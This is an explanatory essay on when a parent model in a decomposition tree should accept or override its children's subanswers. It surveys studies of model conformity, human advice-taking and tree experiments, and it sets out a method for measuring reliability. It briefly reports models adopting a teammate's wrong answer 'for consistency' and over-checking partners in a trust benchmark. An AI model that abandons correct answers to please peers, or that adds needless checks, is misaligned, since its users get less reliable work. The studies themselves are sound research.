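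When contradicted, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, changed its answer 84 percent of the time if its original answer was visible and 88 percent if it was hidden. o1-preview, an early OpenAI model that reasons before answering, behaved more like Gemma 3 12B, changing its answer 36 percent of the time if the original was visible and 82 percent if it was hidden.

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether the models were merely copying their first answers. They gave Gemma a very easy task, picking the even number out of two, and in some trials replaced its first answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the substituted answer 74.5 percent of the time and its real first answer 8.8 percent of the time, so it must have been reading the question again.

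The bias also depended on the answer's stated source. When the researchers attributed the visible first answer to another model of similar size, the model changed it 33 percent of the time, about as often as when the answer was hidden. The designer of a tree can therefore alter how often a parent overrides its children without changing either. A parent will probably override more if it writes its own answer first and keeps it in view, and defer more if it reads the subanswers first. It might also defer more if its own draft is attributed to another worker.

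### How people treat advice

People tend to make the opposite mistake, giving less weight to someone else's opinion than to their own. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) call this egocentric discounting in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*. Researchers usually study it by asking someone for an estimate, showing them an adviser's estimate, and letting them revise their own. *Seeking advice*, a later paper, calls underweighting other people's estimates the most consistent finding in this field.

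One explanation, from Yaniv (2012), is that people know the reasons for their own opinion but not for anyone else's. People in these studies also remember their first estimate, so the fairest comparison is with models that can see their first answer. By contrast, the committees that Shi and colleagues studied received a model's answers already filled in, and they corrected fewer of its mistakes. For people, too, committing to an answer before seeing another one may matter a good deal.

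When the answer is a number, the parent can average its own estimate with the child's instead of choosing between them. Suppose a kangaroo's pouch is 12 inches deep, the parent guesses 8 and the child returns 14. The average is 11, which is closer than either. Averaging won't always beat the better estimate, but its error can never exceed the average of the two errors. *Seeking advice*, citing Soll and Larrick (2009) among others, reports that averaging is usually the most successful strategy, yet people combine the two estimates in only some cases. The rest of the time, they behave as if they had to choose one opinion and discard the other. A parent does have to choose when the subanswer is yes or no, but many subanswers are quantities that it can average.

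People also make poor use of extra advisers. Yaniv reports that people give others' opinions about the same total weight whether they have two, four or eight advisers. *Using advice from multiple sources to revise and improve judgments* (2007) found that advice still improved people's judgments substantially, though less than it could have.

*Behavioural responses to advice contexts* accepts that people in these experiments would do better if they took more advice, but does not treat discounting as a mistake, because trusting the wrong person outside the laboratory can do serious harm. The right weight also depends on the adviser. In a recent forecasting experiment with 69 people, Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, found that people who received two AI recommendations gave their own first judgment about a third of the weight. That is an equal share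 among three opinions, which would be about right if all three were equally accurate and independent, but too much if the AI systems were much better than the person.

### Larger and newer models

The open models in these experiments are much less capable than the best systems of late 2026, and larger models seem to conform less often. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), models faced seven peers that all gave the same wrong answer. Models with up to 4 billion parameters conformed 27.8 percent of the time, compared with 10.4 percent for those with 7 to 14 billion and 7.1 percent for those with at least 27 billion. The smallest group had only two models, so its figure is the least certain.

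Models of the same size can also differ in how often they adopt a supplied answer. Kawada and Kellis compared two Llama models with 70 billion parameters on word problems. The older one adopted the supplied answer 34,564 times and gave its own 20,380 times, while the newer one was nearly balanced, with 25,322 and 22,597. But the newer model still adopted every wrong logic solution that it had rejected. A parent may therefore override answers appropriately on one kind of question and still accept any answer on another.

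The form of the question can make an even bigger difference. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) tested 23 open-weight models. Each model first answered alone and was then told that several peers unanimously preferred a different answer. When the peers were wrong, the models abandoned 22.8 percent of their correct answers on multiple-choice questions and 71.0 percent on questions that required them to recall a fact without options.

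Some of that difference may be reasonable, because independent peers are less likely to agree on a wrong answer by chance when there are many possible answers. The models couldn't know that the experimenters had chosen the wrong answer. How often a model abandons correct answers shows how much damage a bad source can do, but to judge whether its policy is good, we also need to know how often it accepts correct answers from others.

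A model that starts out wrong can also switch to a different wrong answer. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026), when every peer gave the same wrong answer, 56.8 percent of the models' initially wrong answers changed to match it. This leaves accuracy unchanged, but the errors become correlated. If several parents read the same bad subanswer, a later vote among them may fail to correct it.

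Giving the parent the child's reasoning doesn't reliably help either. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) examined 487 cases in which a model kept its answer when it saw only its peers' answers, but adopted a peer's answer after reading the full reasoning. The model went from wrong to right in 30 percent of these cases, from right to wrong in 34 percent, and from one wrong answer to another in 36 percent. These models weren't good at telling whether the reasoning that persuaded them was sound.

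Stronger models can make the same mistake. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) gives examples in which the large models DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.6 answered correctly alone, then adopted a teammate's natural error. One question was about who played Geena Davis's husband in *A League of Their Own*. DeepSeek-V3.2 correctly answered Bill Pullman on its own, but its teammate named Christopher McDonald, who played her husband in *Thelma & Louise*. DeepSeek-V3.2 noted that the question was about *A League of Their Own*, but still gave McDonald as its final answer. In another example, it wrote that it would follow the teammate's conclusion "for consistency". These examples show that a parent can find the flaw in a subanswer and still return it, but because they were selected, they don't show how often this happens.

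Larger models will therefore probably make the same kinds of error, but not necessarily at the same rates. The 2.58 for Gemma 3 12B and the 93 percent on logic puzzles aren't reliable estimates for a different parent.

*Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) tested more recent models on the related problem of dealing with an imperfect partner. Each of its 324 scenarios involves three decisions, such as whether to rely on the partner's work, pay to check it, or help the partner improve. The instructions state the costs and how the partner behaves, so the researchers could calculate the best choice at every step. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three steps in 96.9 percent of scenarios. The other six models did so in 56.5 to 81.5 percent.

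The most common problem was unnecessary checking, not blind trust. In 32 scenarios it was best not to check the partner before starting, but Claude Sonnet 5 paid for a check in 29 of them and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. In one scenario the check cost 0.30 and reduced the expected loss by only 0.046. More than half of the unnecessary checks would have been useless even if they were free, because no result could have changed what the model should do next. A parent node would make the same mistake if it asked a second child about the pouch when the dog is too big under any plausible answer.

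Some models also missed chances to learn about a partner through ordinary work. In one scenario, a model can reserve the routes that two advisers suggest or rely on one adviser alone. Reserving both has a slightly lower expected cost at first (1.837 against 1.860), but it reveals only that at least one route worked. Relying on one adviser shows whether that adviser was right, which improves later choices and lowers the total expected cost from 9.282 to 8.681. In the 15 scenarios with this structure, Claude Sonnet 5 reserved both routes 14 times and GPT-5.6 Sol never did. A parent that always merges its children's answers has the same difficulty, because it can't learn from the result which child to trust next time.

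GPT-5.6 Sol's score shows that a current model can decide very well when to rely on another source if it has explicit rules and costs. The scenarios don't test whether the model would keep a correct answer when a child contradicts it. A parent in a real tree also has to estimate its child's reliability, while these models could work from stated probabilities.

In 24 of the scenarios, the researchers also gave the models the exact probability of each state the partner might be in, so the models only had to choose an action. GPT-6 Luna, another OpenAI model, corrected four of its six mistakes but made three new ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected six of its eight but made five new ones. Telling a parent exactly how reliable its child is may therefore do little to improve its choices.

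## What parents did in working decomposition trees

In a working tree, real workers supply the subanswers, so the parent has to deal with their mistakes. Five experiments between 2020 and 2026 put a person or a model in the parent's position. They differ in how much the parent could see and whether it was free to disagree with the subanswers.

### Parents with little to override with

In 2020, Ought tested whether people who each see one step of an argument can jointly judge the whole argument. For each trial, an expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert had to be at least 90 percent sure whether the claim was true or false, but argued for it either way, using subclaims that were each supported by quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step.

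The parent in this tree was a judge who saw the main claim and its subclaims. The judge had to say how likely the main claim was, assuming that every subclaim was true, so the judge was not allowed to reject a subclaim. The judges also had almost no beliefs of their own about the reviews. People who saw only the main claims guessed correctly on 20 out of 51.

Other judges decided whether the quotations supported each subclaim. At least four people rated every step from 0 to 100 percent, and Ought compared a chosen percentile of their ratings with a threshold. For example, the 25th percentile of the ratings 10, 20, 30 and 40 is 17.5, so the step fails if the threshold is 50. The tree counted as true only if every step passed. A low percentile gives the most sceptical judges something close to a veto, so although no parent could override a subclaim, a few sceptical judges of a lower step could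 keep the whole tree from counting as true.

| | Claim alone | Claim with quotations | Claim with subclaims and quotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
| Precision (share of accepted claims that were true) | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Recall (share of true claims accepted) | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Accuracy | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

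These figures are optimistic because Ought chose the percentile and threshold for each column after seeing the ratings, aiming for the highest recall that kept precision above 80 percent. For the full trees, it chose the 1st percentile and a threshold of 23 percent, which nearly amounts to rejecting any step that one judge found very doubtful. With the median rating and a threshold of 75 percent, precision on the same trees falls to 60 percent and recall to 25 percent. The data also don't show whether adding subclaims made a real difference.

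Recall was low partly because every step had to pass. The full trees averaged 4.2 steps, so if steps passed independently, an 81 percent pass rate for each step in a true tree would produce a recall of 0.42.

Ought also examined the errors under a middling rule, which used the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50. Nine false claims passed, and in eight of those cases judges had overlooked that a key piece of evidence was missing. One claim was that a reviewer was glad to see a film's political statement spread around the world despite a ban in China. Its subclaims were that the reviewer emphasised the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading. But the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. All the subclaims could be true and the main claim still false, so permission to reject subclaims wouldn't have helped. The judge needed to notice that the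 subclaims didn't establish the main claim.

Judges following the same rule rejected twelve true claims. In eight of those trees, mistakes by the expert who built the argument contributed substantially to the rejection. A parent who had read the review could have accepted the claim despite its poor support, but these judges had only the argument.

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, put a language model in a similar position. They trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to summarise a book in pieces, then to summarise the joined summaries, and so on until one summary covered the whole book. Books with hundreds of thousands of words needed three rounds. Above the bottom level, the model received its children's summaries and as many earlier summaries from its own level as would fit, but none of the book's text.

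One child read a passage of *Pride and Prejudice* in which someone asks the heroine for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he is asking for a dance, but the child had only the passage, and its summary said that he asked for "her hand in marriage". A parent could catch this error only if another summary mentioned the dance. A parent also cannot restore a small detail that a child leaves out, even if that detail later solves a murder.

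Training also did little to reward parents for catching such mistakes. People compared pairs of candidate summaries and judged them only against the text the model had received, so a parent's summary that repeated the marriage proposal would look accurate, and one that corrected it to a dance would seem to have made something up. Each summary was rewarded separately, so a parent received no extra reward when its correction improved the summary of the whole book.

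Wu and colleagues tested the system on 40 popular books published in 2020, too recently for the model to have seen them in training. Two people read each book and rated the summaries from 1 to 7. The best model got a 6 for just over 5 percent of its summaries, but on average its summaries were significantly worse than those written by people. Whole-book summaries also got lower ratings than summaries from any of the separate summarising tasks. Wu and colleagues attribute this to errors building up at each level. The change of standard must also matter, since people who had read the book could see mistakes that someone comparing a summary with its input would miss.

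Two other results suggest where the losses occurred. Extra training on the lowest summaries generally improved the ratings one level up, though the researchers didn't measure this systematically. A separate model that answered questions about stories using only the summaries also did better with those one level below the root than with the final one, scoring 21.0 and 18.5 respectively for overlap with the correct answers. The root had therefore left out useful material that its children had supplied. A shorter summary has to omit something, so this isn't quite overriding, but it affects a reader who needs that material in much the same way.

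Unlike the parent, a human overseer can follow an odd-looking fact in the final summary down the tree to the original passage and correct it.

### Does the final answer depend on the subanswers?

The parent in the Scooby-Doo example had more information, because Radhakrishnan and colleagues gave it the original question with all the subquestions and subanswers. It could ignore the subanswers, but it had to choose an answer without writing any reasoning first. That may have made it more likely to follow them, since Kawada and Kellis later found that one model adopted fewer wrong answers when it wrote more before replying.

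The researchers compared five ways of answering. In the first two, the model answered directly, either with no examples or after reading example questions and answers. In the third, it reasoned in ordinary steps before answering. In the last two, it first wrote subquestions and answered them, all in one context in the fourth method and each in its own context in the fifth. Only the fifth is a decomposition tree in the full sense.

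| Method | Accuracy (%) | Effect of cutting the reasoning | Answers changed by a planted mistake (%) | Change in accuracy with a misleading prompt (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 72.8 | – | – | −34.1 |
| Direct answer after examples | 79.7 | – | – | −10.5 |
| Ordinary steps | 86.0 | 10.8 | 9.6 | −11.3 |
| Subquestions in one context | 85.6 | 11.7 | 28.7 | −16.0 |
| Subquestions in separate contexts | 81.8 | 20.5 | 33.6 | −3.6 |

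To measure the effect of cutting, the researchers removed steps from the end of the reasoning, trying every possible length, and asked for an answer based on what was left. The figure is roughly the average percentage of answers that differed from the original, so a higher number means the model needed more of its reasoning to reach the same answer.

The researchers planted mistakes by having the same model put an error into one step and then rewrite everything after it. They did this at three random places in each piece of reasoning. The parent therefore usually received a consistent but wrong set of subanswers, which is harder to catch than one subanswer that clashes with the rest.

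The 33.6 percent doesn't measure how often the parent deferred. One question was whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore, and the subanswers gave 1996 and 2004. If the planted mistake changes 1996 to 1998, a parent that relies completely on the subanswers will still say yes. If it changes 1996 to 2006 and the parent still says yes, the parent has ignored the subanswer. The experiment counts both cases as an unchanged answer. It also doesn't distinguish a right answer that became wrong from a wrong answer that became right.

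The accuracy figures are more useful for comparing deference with override, because the direct answers show how well the parent could do alone. With examples, the parent alone scored 79.7 percent, so the tree added only 2.1 points. On yes-or-no questions that required several facts, such as whether two bands had the same number of members, the tree raised accuracy from 77.0 to 83.0 percent. On elementary science questions, it lowered accuracy from 88.0 to 85.7 percent. A parent that could recognise the science questions would have done better by answering them itself. It would have done better still by reasoning step by step in one context, which beat the tree on all four sets of questions.

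The tree may still be worth using for oversight despite its lower accuracy, because an overseer learns little from steps that don't affect the model's answer. Radhakrishnan and colleagues hope that overseers will read the steps and reject answers that rest on bad steps.

In every 1,000 questions, ordinary step-by-step reasoning gets 140 wrong and the tree gets 182 wrong. Suppose an overseer can't find any of the 140 errors by reading, because the written steps have too little to do with the answers. The tree would then let fewer errors through if the overseer caught more than 42 of its 182 errors, or just over 23 percent, without also rejecting right answers. Whether overseers could do this is an open question, and the researchers say future work should test whether faithful reasoning helps people detect bad behaviour.

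The tree was more accurate when a user remarked that a particular wrong answer was probably right. This was the more damaging of the two kinds of misleading prompt averaged in the table's last column. It lowered the accuracy of ordinary step-by-step reasoning from 86.0 to 64.7 percent and that of answering subquestions in one context from 85.6 to 56.5 percent, while the tree's accuracy fell only from 81.8 to 72.6 percent.

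The user's remark usually didn't affect the children because they saw only their own subquestions. When something has misled the parent but not its children, following their answers can keep the error out of the parent's answer. This is a strong reason to defer when the original question contains an opinion, since only the parent has to read it.

The subanswers sometimes supported more than one choice, and the parent could still pick the right one. Radhakrishnan and colleagues would have preferred the parent's output to include an explanation of its choice. Without one, an overseer can't tell whether the parent used good judgment or guessed correctly.

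### Parents with permission to fix mistakes

In *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning*, Hernández-Gutiérrez, Nikitin and colleagues (2025) explicitly allowed the parent to override its children's answers. Their system uses Llama 3 70B, a 2024 model from Meta, to split a problem, solve the pieces and merge the results. Each child receives only its own piece. The parent receives its whole problem, the pieces and their solutions, with the instruction that if it finds mistakes, "you can fix the mistakes while you merge the sub-solutions".

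In one task, the system had to take the letter at a given position in each word of a list and write the letters out in order. The researchers measured how often each kind of step succeeded, using 100 problems per list length. The first four columns of results come from a version whose instructions contained examples of other tasks, and the last column comes from a version with examples of the same task.

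| Words in the list | Splits correct | Smallest pieces solved correctly | Merges correct | Final answers correct | Final answers correct with examples of the same task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.80 |
| 70 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.28 | 0.84 |
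| 90 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 0.45 |

With 90 words, nine out of ten of the smallest pieces were right, but the final answer was right only about one time in nine because one wrong letter anywhere makes it wrong. Small improvements in the steps can therefore raise final accuracy a lot. With 70 words, examples of the same task raised success on the smallest pieces from 0.93 to 0.98 and on merges from 0.85 to 0.96, and final accuracy rose from 0.28 to 0.84.

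Parents were allowed to fix mistakes, but errors still reached the root. Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues report that children's errors often carry over into the parent's solution, and they show an example in which a child's wrong letters pass straight into the final answer. Parents also got worse at merging as the lists grew, so they added many errors of their own in long lists.

The researchers' formula for the accuracy of the whole tree extends the earlier m × rᵏ by adding a factor for the chance of a correct split and giving each child its own accuracy. Even with perfect children, the tree can't be more accurate than the chance of a correct split times the chance of a correct merge. If a parent always splits correctly but merges correctly only 81 percent of the time, it should not decompose a problem that it could solve directly 85 percent of the time. The formula also implies that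 splitting can't help unless each piece is easier than the original problem.

The formula doesn't apply if the parent can repair its children's errors. The researchers point out that the parent is then solving the whole problem itself, with the subanswers as extra information that may or may not help. Its accuracy no longer has to depend on the children's, and it can be right even when they are all wrong.

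One example of this occurred at the root. The task was to replace each word in a list with its length and then reverse the order, and one subproblem needed another's result. The model left some of the data out of the first subproblem, and the gap carried over to the second, but the root still returned the right answer.

The original fault was in the parent's question, not the child's answer. It was also unusually easy to spot, because the question asked the child to "reverse the following list" and no list followed. If a child had the whole list and returned 6 instead of the correct 7, nothing about the answer would look odd.

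The researchers found that in such cases the model tried to solve the original problem directly, and they call a successful attempt a recovery. They don't say how often these attempts failed, or how often a parent changed a subanswer that was already right. The example shows that overriding can lead to a correct answer, but not how often it does.

Solving the problem directly is also a poor fallback for a parent that discards its children's answers on a long list, where the tree is most useful. On this task, step-by-step reasoning with a similar amount of computation was at least as good as the tree for lists of up to about five words, but the tree was better from about seven words. The parent does at least have the list, whereas a parent summarising summaries couldn't have gone back to the book.

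### Managers that can't do the work themselves

*SwarmBench* limits override in a different way. It tested ten models as parents on eight tasks, with 50 examples per task. The parent creates helpers, chooses which of six smaller models each one uses, and combines their results. The benchmark forbids the parent to use tools or answer the task itself, and withholds part of the material from it, to reduce the influence of the parent's own knowledge. The parent can choose between its helpers' results, rewrite them or ask again, but it has little chance to replace them with its own answer.

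The parents' average scores varied widely, even though all of them used the same pool of helpers. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored highest, at 50.5 out of 100, and Qwen3-30b-a3b, a much smaller model, scored lowest, at 25.2. The helper models averaged between 17.9 and 24.4 when working alone. A parent's skill therefore matters even when it can't do the work itself, although these scores don't show whether the better parents combined answers well, wrote good instructions, or chose good helpers.

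To assess combining separately, the researchers had another language model read the record of each run and score how well the parent split the task, delegated, and combined the results. Combining consistently scored lowest, and weaker models did especially badly at it. The largest drops came in writing long surveys and filling tables from web searches, where the parent has to turn many partial results into one. A person also scored a sample of the runs, and their scores for combining had a correlation of 0.73 with the model's, so the model's scores are informative but far from exact.

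The failures of combining listed in the scoring instructions include waiting for the helpers and then ignoring what they return, and trusting one helper uncritically when the evidence conflicts. The first would often be a form of overriding, and the second is deference. Both lower the same score, so a parent with a low score might need to follow its helpers more or to question them more. The researchers report no separate rate for either failure.

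The instructions also tell the scoring model to disregard whether the final answer was correct. A parent that sensibly ignored a bad result could therefore lose marks if it didn't explain why.

One experiment bears on whether a parent benefits from knowing its children's record. The researchers extracted lessons from GPT-5.4's earlier runs and gave them to the model before new runs. The lessons covered general ways of working, small practical tips, and each helper model's strengths and weaknesses. Together they raised scores on all four tasks tested, by 0.25 to 6.5 points. Leaving out the lessons about the helpers lowered average scores the most, by 2.5 points, compared with 1.8 for the tips and 1.2 for the ways of working.

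Those differences are small. When the researchers repeated some of their other tests five times, the scores typically varied by about one point between runs. The descriptions may also have helped the parent pick better helpers without making it better at judging their answers.

Claude Haiku 4.5 did better on three of four tasks when it managed a tree than when it worked alone with the same amount of money to spend. In writing long surveys, for example, the tree scored 40.5 and the single model 31.3. The exception was finding the cause of software failures. These results are evidence that a parent can get useful work out of its children, but they don't show that it can correctly choose which of their answers to reject.

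### The missing counts

None of these five experiments measured how many correct subanswers the parents discarded or how many wrong ones they accepted. Those counts can't be inferred from final accuracy. For example, if two parents each have children that are right on 80 of 100 questions, a parent that always defers gets 80 right. A parent that corrects 10 of the 20 wrong subanswers but replaces 10 of the 80 correct ones with mistakes also gets 80 right.

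Suppose better children get 95 questions right and the parents behave as before. The first parent gets 95 right. The second still corrects half of the wrong subanswers and makes one in eight of the right ones wrong, so it gets only about 86. The first set of scores alone gave no reason to prefer either parent.

The experiments also didn't record how the parent would have answered each subquestion before it saw the child's answer, so we can't tell whether a parent that used a subanswer was deferring to it or would have given the same answer without it. None of the experiments ran the same tree twice, once with a parent that had to defer and once with a parent that could override, which would be the most direct way to find out whether the overrides helped.

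## Measuring child reliability and parent knowledge in a tree of one's own

The owner of a tree can collect the counts that those experiments left out. The work is mostly repetition, because the parent has to answer every test question several times, with and without its children's answers, and the most informative cases about overriding are rare.

### Testing the workers separately

The test needs questions with known answers at every node, not just at the root. For the kangaroo question, these are the dog's breed and height, the depth of the pouch, and the final answer, "no". The best source of questions is the tree's own log, because it contains the subquestions parents actually generate, including badly worded ones.

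The rules for marking answers can also change a child's measured reliability. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, tested a system that answers questions about databases. On BIRD, a public set of questions, its results matched the reference answers exactly 54.2 percent of the time. When a language model graded the same run more sensibly, for example by accepting 0.83 for 83 percent, the measured accuracy was 72.9 percent, and with a rebuilt version of that grader it was 82.6 percent. A child's measured reliability could shift just as much, so the owner should settle the rules first and apply the same ones to parent and child.

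The parent then answers each question and its subquestions without seeing any subanswers, and states its confidence. It should answer both because it may later override a single subanswer or the whole conclusion. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024), which concerns people who receive AI recommendations, explains that researchers need this earlier answer to compare the final decision with what the person or the AI would have achieved alone, and with the best possible combination of the two.

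These answers should be kept in a separate context because Kumaran and colleagues found that a model is less likely to change an answer it can see. If the real tree makes the parent write a draft before it reads the subanswers, the later tests should also show the parent that draft.

One attempt per question isn't enough, since a model's answers vary between runs. Kawada and Kellis sampled each model 48 times per question, using half of the samples to select questions by difficulty and the other half to measure accuracy on them. Without that split, lucky answers can inflate the measure of parent knowledge. Suppose a parent is right half the time on every question, and the owner calls a question easy if the parent gets it right four times out of four. One question in 16 will qualify by chance. Parent knowledge on these "easy" questions would be 1.00 if measured on the same four answers, but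 near 0.50 if measured on four new answers to each question.

The children also answer alone, several times each, with the same wording and tools they have in the tree. This gives r for each kind of question and a set of real wrong answers.

### Supplying right and wrong subanswers

Next, the parent answers each question again in new contexts, once with a correct subanswer, once with a wrong one and once with none. The run with no subanswer shows how often the parent changes its answer even without a subanswer to prompt it. Accuracy in the three conditions gives P⁺, P⁻ and G, which determine the reliability frontier described earlier.

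The wrong subanswers should mainly be ones the children actually gave, because invented errors are often too easy to catch. Venkat and Anjali planted eight kinds of error in correct answers, and their system withheld 70 to 100 percent of the altered answers, depending on the kind of error. It withheld only 43.7 percent of the wrong answers the model produced itself. It had also withheld at least a third of the correct answers before they planted the errors, so some of its apparent success with planted errors was indiscriminate.

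*MedPhysBench* (2026), a test of calculations in medical physics, has a similar weakness. Five leading models caught at least 96.7 percent of its planted errors, but many of those errors were large, which made them much easier to catch. Of the planted errors, 85 percent changed the final result by 5 percent or more, and over half changed it by more than 20 percent.

Children make most of their genuine errors on hard questions, so if the owner measures P⁻ on those errors and P⁺ on everything else, the difference will partly reflect how hard the questions are. It is better to run the child repeatedly on the same question until it has given both a right and a wrong answer.

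If the child never gives a wrong answer, the tree's owner will have to invent one. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) describes a way to check whether invented errors are realistic. The researchers collected 100 pieces of reasoning in which a model had made its own calculation errors, then measured how many of those exact errors their error generator also produced.

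### Counting the four outcomes

A parent can follow or override a subanswer, which may be correct or wrong, so there are four possible outcomes. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines these outcomes for people who receive advice from AI, using their first answer, the advice and their final answer. The definitions cover only questions on which the first answer and the advice disagree.

The table shows invented results for 1,000 two-option questions. The child is right on 800, and the parent is right on 650 when it answers without seeing the child's answer. Their errors are independent, so they disagree on 410.

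| | Parent follows | Parent overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Subanswer right, parent alone wrong (280 questions) | 196 | 84 |
| Subanswer wrong, parent alone right (130 questions) | 52 | 78 |

*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) turns counts like these into two rates. This parent follows 70 percent of the correct subanswers that it needs and overrides 60 percent of the wrong ones that it could correct. Although both rates are above 50 percent, overriding gains 78 right answers and loses 84, so the parent gets 794 questions right, compared with 800 if it had always deferred.

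The mix of right and wrong subanswers in the test can hide this. If the owner had supplied equal numbers of each, the same rates would have given 60 answers gained for every 30 lost. The owner should therefore apply the measured rates to the number of disagreements the tree produces in real use.

Even an excellent judge looks worse after this correction. Half of the items in *MedPhysBench* contain a planted error, but few calculations that reach a clinic contain errors. A parent that matched the best models on this benchmark would override about 96.7 percent of wrong subanswers and about 4 percent of right ones. If only 2 percent of its subanswers were wrong, about two thirds of its overrides would reject a right one.

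When a question has more than two options, the parent may also return a third answer that neither worker gave alone. The owner should count those cases separately, because a parent can be right to reject a subanswer and still replace it with another wrong answer.

### An average that hides two opposite results

Pooling all the questions can hide a serious problem. Suppose half the questions are easy for the parent and half are hard, and a child with r = 0.80 on both kinds supplies the subanswers.

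| | Easy | Hard | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| G, accuracy with no subanswer | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.575 |
| P⁺, accuracy after a right subanswer | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.915 |
| P⁻, accuracy after a wrong subanswer | 0.55 | 0.08 | 0.315 |
| Reliability frontier | 0.93 | 0.16 | 0.43 |
| Accuracy with this child | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.795 |

The child looks safe overall because 0.80 is far above the pooled frontier of 0.43. It raises accuracy on hard questions from 0.20 to 0.70 but lowers accuracy on easy ones from 0.95 to 0.89. If the parent saw subanswers only on hard questions, its overall accuracy would be about 0.82.

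The parent could also make better use of the child on hard questions, where it scores 0.70 but would score 0.80 by copying the child every time. The best simple arrangement is to let the parent answer easy questions alone and copy the child on hard ones, which gives 0.875.

All of this assumes that the child is equally reliable on both kinds of question. If its reliability of 0.80 is an average of 0.95 on easy questions and 0.65 on hard ones, seeing its subanswers raises the parent's accuracy on easy questions slightly, to 0.96. So the owner has to measure r within each group as well. The groups also have to be based on something the tree can observe while running, such as the topic or the confidence the parent stated beforehand. They can't be based on whether the parent gets the question right, because the tree doesn't know that for a new question.

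### How many questions are enough

In the example with 1,000 questions, overriding changed the result on 162, and deference came out ahead by six. That lead is almost no evidence that deference is better, because the standard error of the difference is about √162, or 13 questions. The true difference could lie anywhere from 31 questions in favor of deference to 19 in favor of overriding.

For a 95 percent confidence level and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference, the number of questions needed is roughly

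7.8 × q ÷ d²

Here q is the share of questions that exactly one of the two policies gets right, and d is the difference in accuracy that the owner wants to detect. If q is 0.162, detecting a difference of five percentage points takes about 500 questions, and two points takes about 3,200.

Estimating how often the parent overrides wrong subanswers also takes many questions. An estimate accurate to within 10 percentage points requires about 100 cases in which the child was wrong and the parent was right on its own. These make up 13 percent of the questions in the example, so the owner would need about 770 questions. If parent and child share most of their errors, such cases might make up only 2 percent, and the owner would need 5,000. Supplying wrong subanswers on purpose reduces the number of questions needed to estimate the override rate, but it can't show how often such cases arise in normal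 use.

Accurate workers make the problem worse because they produce fewer wrong answers to study. Before testing a revised rule on a second set of questions, Spider, Venkat and Anjali decided that fewer than 100 wrong answers would be too few for firm conclusions. Only 73 of the 983 graded answers were wrong.

Answers to questions from the same tree often reflect the same misunderstanding, so they aren't fully independent evidence. If each tree supplies ten questions whose errors have a correlation of 0.1, then 1,000 questions provide about as much information as 530 independent ones. Venkat and Anjali handled a similar problem by resampling whole databases instead of single answers when they calculated their margins of error. A tree's owner can calculate margins of error the same way by resampling whole trees.

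### Results that don't carry over

A rule that works on the test questions may fail on the questions the tree receives later. In two runs on BIRD, when the system's final database query returned nothing, its answer was right only 6.5 and 3.2 percent of the time. On Spider, such answers were right 73.0 percent of the time. A parent that had learned from BIRD to reject empty results would have discarded mostly right answers on Spider.

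When the parent and children run on the same model, the wrong subanswers need to be chosen with particular care. When Kawada and Kellis tested a model's usual mistakes, the model already assigned the mistake a higher probability than the correct answer on 77 to 96 percent of the questions. Using errors from a different model would therefore make P⁻ look too high and the parent look more resistant than it is.

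Memorized answers also make the parent look better than it is. If the test questions appeared in its training data, G and P⁻ will both be too high, and overriding will seem safer than it is on new questions. The remedy is to write or generate new questions. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, built a simulated back office for an online shop, with refunds, recalls and damage reports, that can generate new tasks on demand. They caution that a model could still learn the generator's structure.

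### Tracing a wrong root answer

When the root is wrong and the owner knows the correct answer at every node, the obvious way to find the error is to start at the root and work down. If the parent contradicted a correct subanswer, the override is suspect. If the parent followed subanswers that were all correct, the error is in how it combined them or how it split the question. If the parent followed a wrong subanswer, the owner repeats the check on that child.

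When a child makes a mistake and the parent fails to catch it, either node could plausibly be at fault. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a benchmark for tracing such failures, attributes the error to a later checker if catching it was explicitly that checker's job. This convention is reasonable, but an owner who wants to improve the children also needs to know where the mistake began, so it is worth recording both the origin and the missed check.

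Language models aren't very good at finding the exact fault by reading the record of a failed run. Banerjee, Nair and Borogovac (2025), in *Where Did It All Go Wrong?*, had panels of model analysts read such records from teams of agents. The panels named the responsible agent about 68 percent of the time but the exact step only 27 to 29 percent of the time. They did almost as well when they weren't shown the correct answer to the task. The analysts ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so newer models may do better.

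High scores on this kind of test can also be misleading. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that a rule that always names the last step, without reading anything, matched the official label 67 to 96 percent of the time. On failures where re-running the task could confirm the decisive step, the rule did about as well as chance. Only 66 of the 596 failures in their own collection had such a step; the others lacked one mostly because the agent had given up. An automatic tracer for a decomposition tree should at least beat a rule that always blames the root.

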